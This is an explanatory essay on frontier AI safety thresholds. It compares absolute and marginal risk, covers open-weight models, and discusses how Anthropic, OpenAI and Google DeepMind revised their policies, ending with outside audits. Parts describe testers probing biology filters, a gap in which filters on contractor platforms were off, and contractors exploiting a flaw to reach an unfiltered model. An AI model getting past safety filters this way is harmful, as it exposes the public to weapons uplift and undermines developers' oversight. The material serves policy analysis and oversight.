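Much of the burden of Fable 5's first filter came from its imprecision. Anthropic removed most of the unnecessary blocks in about two months, without announcing any change in its view of how dangerous the model was. In the worked example, halving the burden of safeguards from 1 unit to 0.5 would make them worthwhile above a 5% chance of danger instead of 10%. The developer would then keep them even after a failed test, when the chance is 8%. A company that builds precise filters before it needs them can therefore act on weaker evidence. If it starts late, it may have to choose between blocking nearly a whole field of science and delaying the model for everyone.

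## Whether to count total risk or only the risk a model adds

A developer deciding whether safeguards are justified also has to decide which risk to count. A new model may help many dangerous people, some of whom could have got the same help from another company's model. Strong safeguards look necessary if the developer counts all of these people, but if it counts only those who had no alternative, the same safeguards may seem to burden customers while protecting almost nobody.

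### Capability, risk and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Absolute risk is the total danger the model poses, and marginal risk is the danger it adds to what other models already pose. A developer can estimate either risk with or without safeguards.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 groups want a model's help with an attack. A new model without filters would help all of them, but 70 could get equally good help from another company. Filters would stop the new model from helping 80% of the groups with that alternative and 80% of those without it.

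| | No filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Groups the model helps (absolute) | 100 | 20 |
| Groups it helps that had no alternative (marginal) | 30 | 6 |

The model is equally capable in all four cases, so a capability threshold would treat them alike.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report defined absolute risk a little differently, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Because these practices include safeguards, a company with very dangerous models and excellent filters could still report a low absolute risk.

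### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted forms of one model, show how far risk can vary while capability stays the same. When they launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable's filters kept it from making any progress on the company's cyber tests, although the testers did not try to get around the filters. Anthropic gave Mythos, without the cyber filters, to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure.

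Anyone can use Fable, so its risk depends mostly on its filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past them and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. The risk from Mythos depends more on whether the organisations Anthropic has chosen are trustworthy and protect their accounts.

The filters are separate from the model, so a thief who copied the weights would get the same unprotected model whichever product they came from. Even nearly perfect filters on Fable would therefore not reduce the danger from a stolen copy.

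### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on when the comparison starts and which other models it includes. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project with 2023 tools, and each new model raises that chance by a fifth over the previous one. A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubles the chance.

If the developer compares each model with the latest tools, every model adds 20% and none crosses the threshold. If it compares them with the tools of 2023, the fourth model crosses, because four successive 20% increases multiply the group's chance of success by about 2.07. By the tenth model that chance is about 6.2%, and a developer that compares each model with the latest tools still hasn't had to do anything.

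CB-2's suggested baseline of 2023 avoids this, but Anthropic offers that date in a footnote as an example, so its assessors could choose another. The company also uses other baselines. When it launched Fable 5, it described uplift as help that people could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on malicious users, compares the harm people caused with AI to the harm they would have caused without it. The same model could show large uplift on one of these measures and little on another.

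A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against over time, because a control group searching the internet today will find answers written by AI. It also stops distinguishing between models once the first one crosses the threshold, since every later model of similar ability crosses it too, including small, cheap ones that add nothing new. A fixed baseline is therefore useful for showing when a danger has arrived, but a developer also needs higher thresholds or a marginal comparison to tell which new models make the danger worse.

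### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models without the developer's filters. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the most advanced closed ones. On 14 August 2026, just over nine weeks after Fable 5 came out, the Chinese company Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) describes it as close to Fable 5 in programming and working as an agent. That comparison doesn't cover biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

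In the example of the 100 groups, suppose an open-weight model offers all of them the same help. The closed model's marginal risk falls to zero, even with its filters off, because every group has an alternative, but its absolute risk hasn't changed. All 100 groups can now get help, so the closed model's marginal risk is at its lowest even though the danger to the world is at its highest.

Counting only marginal risk would then give a developer a reason to remove its filters, while counting only absolute risk might lead it to keep filters that inconvenience scientists and no longer stop determined attackers. Filters on popular closed models would probably still stop some attackers, because running a very large model takes money and skill, and some attackers will use whatever is easiest.

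Counting only added risk is much less favourable to a company that publishes its model's weights. If filters on the existing closed models let only 20 of 100 groups through, an open-weight model of the same ability helps the other 80 as well. Its publisher cannot fairly argue that the capability already existed, because the other companies were restricting access to it.

Open-weight models also complicate marginal risk because the leading companies help create them. One way is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic warned at the Fable 5 launch that distillation could produce models nearly as capable as its own but without suitable safeguards. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, adds that the company's research spreads to others and that its success attracts investment in competing models. If a leading company subtracts the danger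 from competitors' models when it calculates its own risk, it leaves out the part of that danger it caused.

### The argument from competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

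The argument for counting only the risk a model adds holds if a competitor is certain to release an equally dangerous model without filters. Withholding the model would then protect few people and deprive honest users of it.

If developers count only the risk their own model adds, each can discount a risk they create together. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without filters in the same week, and 30 groups that previously had no source of help now have two. Each company can truthfully say that its model made no difference, because the other company's model would have helped those groups anyway. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the two releases together gave all 30 groups help they didn't have before.

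Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one company's restraint would achieve anything by itself, but not for deciding whether the danger is acceptable or whether governments should make all the companies stop. A company that reports only its marginal risk may be making a defensible choice for itself while hiding the reason for collective action.

Anthropic's policy contains some protection against this. The company promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from others. If it decides that the absolute risk across the industry is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish:

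- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Normally it needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The extra approval makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and would presumably judge what counts as a major role. The Board and the Trust are also part of Anthropic's own governance. Both of the company's 2026 Risk Reports rated its risks as low or very low, so the public has not yet seen how the procedure works when the rated risks are higher.

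The policy is also meant to make competitors' behaviour a reason for more caution. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety, delaying its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. This rewards restraint by others, but the promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

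### Thresholds for risk itself

Capability thresholds are an indirect way to limit harm. A developer could instead say how much harm it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to do this with a risk threshold, which combines likelihood and severity. For example, a company might promise that its model will add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

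Other industries already do this. American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that has stated its risk limit in advance finds it harder to persuade itself later that a larger risk is acceptable. They add that it can divide its safety budget sensibly between dangers and doesn't have to commit to particular safeguards before it knows which ones work. But someone has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit and how much to spend on reducing harm, and they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

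They suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for risk thresholds to replace them. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most one chance in 10,000 each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about two in a million. If only five groups try, the limit is 20 in a million. The capability threshold would therefore depend on how many groups try, which nobody knows.

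Anthropic published a real estimate of this kind for novel biological weapons in August 2026. Mowshowitz reports its three steps:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A particular well-resourced actor tries to make a weapon of unprecedented danger | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| The weapon is then used or escapes within a decade | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 0.0005% for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 0.2%, 400 times as much. Anthropic put the high end of its overall estimate at one in 50 per decade and cited other estimates as low as one in 20,000. Those totals match the table if there are about ten such actors.

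Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low even without AI, citing past attempts by states to develop such weapons and past accidental releases. He also notes that the steps affect one another, since actors who expect to succeed are more likely to try. A model that makes success easier could therefore raise two of the three numbers.

Estimating how much risk a model adds is even harder than estimating the total risk, because it also requires an estimate of the risk without the model. Some errors would cancel out when the two estimates are compared. If analysts have miscounted the potential attackers, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, and the ratio between them may still be about right. That is some reason to trust claims such as "the model doubles the risk" more than estimates of the risk itself. But developers still need to know roughly how large the original risk was to judge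 whether doubling it is tolerable.

Anthropic calculated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At 0.2%, the high end of its estimate for novel weapons, the expected losses would still be in the tens of billions. A company under commercial pressure would have a strong incentive to choose a lower estimate from a range this wide. Koessler and colleagues list that incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds.

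### Legal definitions

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

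The law also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people can find publicly, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook as an alternative source, but not to a competitor's chatbot.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that future legislation define catastrophic risk in line with California's definition. Anthropic's own safety policy reserves the term for much more severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people could meet California's definition but fall far below the one in Anthropic's policy. When the company calls catastrophic risk low in a Risk Report, it is therefore not necessarily making a claim about the harms the law covers.

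The European Union regulates "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the definition in the EU's AI Act. A systemic risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the European market, and be able to spread widely. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths and leaves companies to define their own measurable tiers of risk.

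The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition sets a moving baseline, so a dangerous model could drop out of it once better ones appeared. A fixed training threshold limits this problem. As Koessler and colleagues note, the Act classifies models as posing systemic risk if their developers used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train them, and that number doesn't rise automatically as the field advances.

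### The contractor filter gap

Any estimate of the risk left after safeguards assumes that the safeguards are on. That assumption failed at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026, when there was a gap in its biological filters on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have shown the filters were off. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

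Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that tested the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

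That is reassuring, but the conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful conversations, because people read almost none of the ones it did not flag. Contractors had also exploited a flaw in April 2026 to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

The gap led Anthropic to revise a published risk rating. In February 2026, the company had rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms. In August, it raised that rating to low because it had learned that its safeguards covered less than it thought. The models had not changed, and nobody had found an attack.

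Tests of filters overstate their protection if the filters don't run on all traffic. If filters stop 95% of harmful requests but run on only 90% of traffic, they stop 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, of all harmful requests. The other 14.5% get through, nearly three times the 5% that the filters miss in tests. The real figure could be worse, because attackers who discover an unfiltered route will prefer it. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any.

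### Observed misuse

Records of actual misuse might be a better guide to risk than estimates. Anthropic's September 2026 report on malicious users covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biology. In the biological cases, people sought help with research that could have contributed to weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful.

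The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further, describing cases in which scientists used the models "to develop biological weapons". The grant case does not support that description, because the system refused to help with the funding proposal. Scientists also do this kind of research for peaceful reasons, so the request alone doesn't show what the person intended.

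Such cases prove that people bring dangerous biological work to commercial models and that filters and investigators catch some of it, so it would be wrong for an assessment to assume that nobody will try. But the cases can't show how often people try. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found and says they are not typical, and it cannot count the attempts it missed.

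Blocked biological requests provide little evidence of uplift because they have no outcome to measure. The report's cyber cases include completed break-ins with identifiable victims, so investigators can ask how much faster or further the attackers got with AI.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers, but the models had also been available for less time, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. A company also can't tell from a blocked request what the person did next. They may have given up, or taken the same question to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company would have a record of it.

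## Should the thresholds be changed?

People who want to change the thresholds disagree about what is wrong with them. Some blame the tests, and some blame the wording. Others want earlier warnings, object to fixed levels altogether, or don't trust companies to judge themselves. Each objection leads to a different proposal, and a change that suits cyber capability may not suit biology or automated research.

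### Keep the thresholds and replace the tests

A threshold defines a level of danger, and a test score is only evidence of whether a model has reached it. When models score near the maximum on a test, the scores become weaker evidence, but this doesn't change the danger itself. Developers should therefore replace the test and keep the threshold.

Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it took fixed tests out of its policy in October 2024. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the Board to approve each one had become impractical. OpenAI similarly tested Astra on newer software flaws without changing the definition of Critical.

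The thresholds are hard to change mainly because an adequate replacement may not exist. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after the company activated its ASL-3 protections, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from known weapons was high. A harder set of biology questions would be another proxy, and models would probably saturate it too. Better tests also can't settle what a threshold's words mean, such as whether "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's threshold means three or three hundred.

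A defender of this position can reply that a threshold is useful even when no test can show whether a model has crossed it, if the developer has decided in advance what to do when in doubt. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The reply succeeds, but it changes the position, because Anthropic relied on a rule for doubtful cases rather than a new test. A developer that keeps its thresholds needs such a rule as well as better tests.

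Replacing the tests works best for cyber capability. After a model completed AISI's small simulated network, AISI built harder ones, and the hardest clearly separated Astra from the model before it. For automated research, evaluators can write longer programming tasks, but Anthropic can also cross the automated research threshold through faster progress across the whole company, which no set of tasks measures. Replacing the tests works worst for biology because nobody can ethically test the final steps.

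### Reword the thresholds as the threat becomes clearer

Developers wrote their first thresholds before their models were close to reaching them, so they had to guess which abilities would matter, and some guesses were wrong. A threshold that describes the wrong ability can lead a company to guard against something harmless or overlook something dangerous. On this view, the company should reword the threshold once it understands the threat better.

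Autonomous replication is the clearest example. Anthropic says it chose this ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided the level it had described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The company has also reworded CB-2 once and the automated AI research threshold twice since its February 2026 rewrite. It says the start of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to define in a way people can check.

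One objection is that the company would be rewording a threshold meant to restrain it, when it may already know roughly how its next model performs. If it can change the threshold as a model approaches it, nobody else can rely on that threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

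Making threshold changes easier to check is better than refusing them all, which would lock in the early mistakes. A developer could judge its next model under both the old and new wording and publish both verdicts. This would take little extra work because the same tests and expert exercises would serve for both. Had Anthropic done this for Mythos 5, readers of the assessment would have learned whether the company thought the model had crossed the February version of CB-2. If the new wording was an honest correction, the company could have explained why the old wording gave a misleading answer.

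Each area needs different rewording. In cyber, OpenAI has described a recognisable danger but needs to define "hardened" and "many" and set a date for comparison. The definition for automated research is unsettled, so more revisions are likely, and they deserve the most scrutiny. CB-1 needs little change because Anthropic already acts as if its models have crossed it. CB-2 mainly needs a statement of what result would count as crossing it.

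### What developers have changed so far

OpenAI published the beta version of its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The table lists notable revisions since then. "Easier" means a model could cross some threshold sooner than before, and "harder" means later.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason | Crossing becomes |
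|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomous replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Ability at that level does not need them | Harder |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for AI research | Fast progress could outpace its ability to assess risks | Easier |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Staff argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, replacing fixed tests and the sixfold buffer | Fixed tests may miss dangers or overstate them | Unclear |
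| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify what calls for more than ASL-3 | Easier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Low and medium levels removed | They played no part in decisions | Little changed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed | It did not meet OpenAI's criteria for a threshold | Harder |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | They add little to the danger at that level | Unchanged, but the response is weaker |
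| February 2026 | Anthropic | Two AI research thresholds become one, at the higher level | None given separately in the change log | Harder |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations removed | None given | Harder |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | New threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None given separately in the change log | Easier |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold refers to doubled progress and not doubled productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Harder than on the looser reading |
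| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Lower Tracked Capability Levels added in two areas | To capture significant but less severe risks | Easier |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | CB-2 requires a substitute for scarce experts but counts smaller disasters | To track the threat better | Mixed, but probably harder for recent models |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold adds a comparison with the fastest past progress | Steady progress should not count as acceleration | Harder |

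Some important revisions changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold, which the last column doesn't show. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had refused to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". After the April 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

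That change is partly a relabeling. The 2025 levels describe what a model can do, and OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so a High model with good filters might pose no more than what the company once called medium risk. The exception for a rival's release is a substantive change, though, because it makes OpenAI's restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor.

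### What the revisions show about motive

Six of the changes in the table made thresholds harder to cross, all by rewording, demoting or removing something that already existed. Four made it easier to cross a threshold, each by adding a new threshold or a lower level. Only the CB-2 revision made part of an existing threshold easier to meet. It lowered the harm required, but it also raised the standard for expertise.

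Self-interest and honest learning would produce much the same pattern, so timing alone can't show why a company reworded a threshold shortly before a model crossed it. A company gives up little by adding a threshold far above its current models, and it has more reason to reword one as its models get close. But people also discover the flaws in a definition when they try to apply it, and they have to apply it carefully only when a model is close.

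The most direct evidence comes from Karnofsky, inside Anthropic, who describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He also says he began pushing for the policy rewrite in February 2025, three months before the company released Claude Opus 4 and a year before it published the rewrite. This timing counts against the idea that Anthropic rushed the rewrite for the sake of a particular model.

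The October 2024 revision is a smaller example, in which Anthropic relaxed rules it had just failed to meet. The company itself disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between assessments and dropped the buffer. It had reasonable grounds for both changes, since the three-month schedule had left its staff too little time to improve their methods.

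A decision against the company's own interest would be better evidence of good faith. Anthropic made one in November 2026, when it declared that it had met the automated AI research threshold. It had revised that threshold three times that year, each time making it harder to meet. But the declaration is weaker evidence because meeting the threshold no longer implied a pause, and because Anthropic made it in a securities filing, where US law penalises misleading statements. The public revisions show which way the thresholds moved and which obligations became lighter. To learn what the people who made the revisions intended, an investigator would need their internal discussions and the test results they had seen at the time.

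### Add earlier warning levels

Evidence of danger emerges piece by piece, so when a threshold covers a whole attack, developers can conclude that a model has not crossed it because one piece is missing. Developers could therefore keep such thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. For each level, they would specify something they can measure and agree in advance how to respond.

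For novel biological weapons, a warning level might depend on how much faster a team finishes a harmless planning task with the model, or on how often an expert has to correct it. When a model reached that level, the developer might widen its filters or ask an outside reviewer to look at the results, even if the model could not replace a leading specialist. The developer would then have to act on worrying but incomplete evidence or justify doing nothing.

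Anthropic says in its current policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Until February 2026, the policy had an earlier threshold, which a model would have crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the rewritten policy kept only the higher threshold. Anthropic removed this early warning in the same month that it admitted having trouble ruling out a threshold crossing, although its Risk Reports may provide some of the same warning.

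If a warning level depends on how much a model speeds up a task, developers would have to keep the task the same from one model to the next, or measure how the difficulty of different tasks compares. Suppose Anthropic had promised to act once graders estimated that a model made a planning task ten times faster. In the crop-protection exercise, graders estimated that the work teams with Mythos 5 did in 16 hours would otherwise have taken 72.5 eight-hour days. That is about 36 times faster, so Mythos 5 would have triggered the warning. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 was only 7.5 times, so that model would have stayed below the level, even though it is newer and more capable, because its teams had different tasks.

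Measurable levels also have a poor record. OpenAI dropped its two lower levels because it considered them irrelevant to its decisions, and Anthropic argued in 2025 that dangerous capabilities do not come in discrete steps. Companies could also train their models to stay just under a published number, or ignore the warning when a model reached it.

These problems are manageable. OpenAI had allowed itself to release models at its low and medium levels, so reaching one changed little. A level that required a specific response would be harder to ignore. Companies would gain less from staying just under a level if doing so didn't count as proof of safety, even though reaching it required action. The steps between levels can be arbitrary, as long as each one gives the developer enough time to prepare for the next level.

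False alarms are a more lasting problem. If every warning led to filters as broad as the first ones on Fable 5, scientists would lose a great deal because of weak evidence. The first response to a warning should therefore be a step that does little harm if the warning is false, such as building a precise filter before it is needed.

Warning levels would be easiest to set in cyber, where AISI's weakly defended network and its hardened one could serve as two levels. For automated research, Anthropic could set a level at one and a half times the normal rate of progress. By the company's private estimate, it would have passed that level by August 2026. Biology needs warning levels most because its final thresholds are the hardest to test. For the same reason, assessors would have to do the most work there to find tasks that predict real danger.

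### Replace fixed levels with argued risk assessments

Anthropic made a more radical change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had presented the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language. Along with recommendations for the industry and Risk Reports every three to six months, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

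#### Karnofsky's argument

The first argument for this change is that nobody can list in advance the safeguards a much more capable model will need. Karnofsky adds that some safeguards the old policy implied were unachievable. People understood its higher levels to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work to similar effect.

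His last premise is that if a finding of danger automatically brings ruinous consequences, the people making the assessment have a reason not to find any. He concludes that a company should describe the risk honestly and set itself separate goals that are ambitious but achievable. He and Anthropic also argue that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

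Karnofsky's account also contains the best evidence for fixed thresholds. He believes Anthropic would not have made its filters for blocking help with weapons as robust as they are without something very much like the old policy. That work required cooperation from researchers, product teams and the partners who host the models, and many of them had other priorities. He thinks it succeeded because the target was difficult but reachable and everyone knew the leadership supported it. By contrast, he worries that the security targets drew effort towards protecting model weights at the expense of ordinary security. If he is right, a threshold helps most when the company can build the safeguards it requires.

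#### The reaction

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its commitment and pause, keep it and eventually use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

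They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also noted that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and feared that some would weaken their promises without copying the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

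According to their analysis, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A company often can't tell how well its competitors protect their models, and in that case the new policy favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured caution.

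Other critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One reader, replying to Karnofsky's essay, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and called the rewrite "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

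The exception's history supports both of them. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version was much broader, covering any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. As written, the promise was conditional. But people outside the company have a fair complaint, because they decided how far to trust it partly from what its employees told them.

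The complaint has persisted. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety published the statement the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, and the organisers also cited the February decision.

#### The first real trial of the new policy

Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 allows a rough comparison of the two policies. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, asks how the declaration changes the company's AI development. Under the old policy, crossing this kind of threshold would have called for security that Karnofsky thought might require pausing for years to build. Under the new one, the company could acknowledge that the threshold had been crossed and continue development.

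On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

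These steps fit Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour has fewer downsides. They also weaken the claim that any slowdown is ruinous, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. But six weeks is much shorter than a delay of years, and Amodei described this delay as proactive. No threshold required it, so outsiders can't predict whether Anthropic will also delay the model after that.

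Risk assessments suit biology well, because the danger there depends heavily on filters and on who is likely to attack. They are also needed for automated research, where monitoring inside the company matters as much as what a model can do, though most of the evidence is not public. Giving up fixed thresholds is hardest to defend in cyber, because tests can produce fairly clear results and a published threshold led OpenAI to warn the public about Astra.

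Anthropic's position on cyber is also inconsistent. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have dropped cyber operations because it thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Four months later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic named offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks that governments should require developers to test for, although its own policy has no threshold for them.

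### Let outsiders set the thresholds or check the verdicts

A company benefits from finding its model safe, while most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the decision. That is a reason to give some of the decision-making power to people with no stake in the result. They could set the thresholds, which means deciding how much danger the public should accept, or take on the more technical task of checking whether a model has crossed one.

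Anthropic accepts much of this. In its current policy, it writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies with employee-like access. He adds that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry.

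#### What outside checks have achieved

METR's reviews show that a check can be useful even when it supports the company's conclusion. In May 2026, METR agreed with a conclusion but showed that evidence behind it was weak. It later judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. AISI reported that its results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical.

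All these judgements came late. METR published its view of the July models in November, and AISI reported on Zero Energy almost three months after OpenAI released Astra. An outside check that comes after a bad release can't prevent it. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see a model while the company was still deciding what to do with it.

A new Illinois law will go beyond reviews by invitation and require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At its recent pace of a new model about every ten weeks, Anthropic would release roughly five models between annual audits. An audit can examine how a company reaches its verdicts, but it will come too late to check most of them individually.

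The value of an outside audit also depends on what the auditors may question. Anthropic already promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right. A reviewer who checked only procedure would probably have found nothing wrong with the rewording of CB-2, provided the Board had approved it and the company had published it on time.

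#### Who would check the checkers?

Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not commit to regular outside review sooner. A reviewer who has seen secret evidence has great authority with the public, and a company that thinks the reviewer is wrong can't easily respond without revealing that evidence. Few organisations are both qualified and independent. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations, and employees' donations could become a major source of funding for the non-profits that might do the reviews. He also admits that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and that the team left it where it is partly because they ran out of time to refine it.

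Even the November declaration may not trigger that compulsory review. The review is required only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated AI research threshold. The company based its declaration on future models, so its staff could argue that no current model requires the review.

If companies choose their own reviewers, they may also look for lenient ones, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators on how rigorously they reason and assign the best ones to developers at random. A pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that no single developer pays for its own assessment, and evaluators might have to wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. These measures would answer most of the objection about independence, but developing enough qualified evaluators would take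 time.

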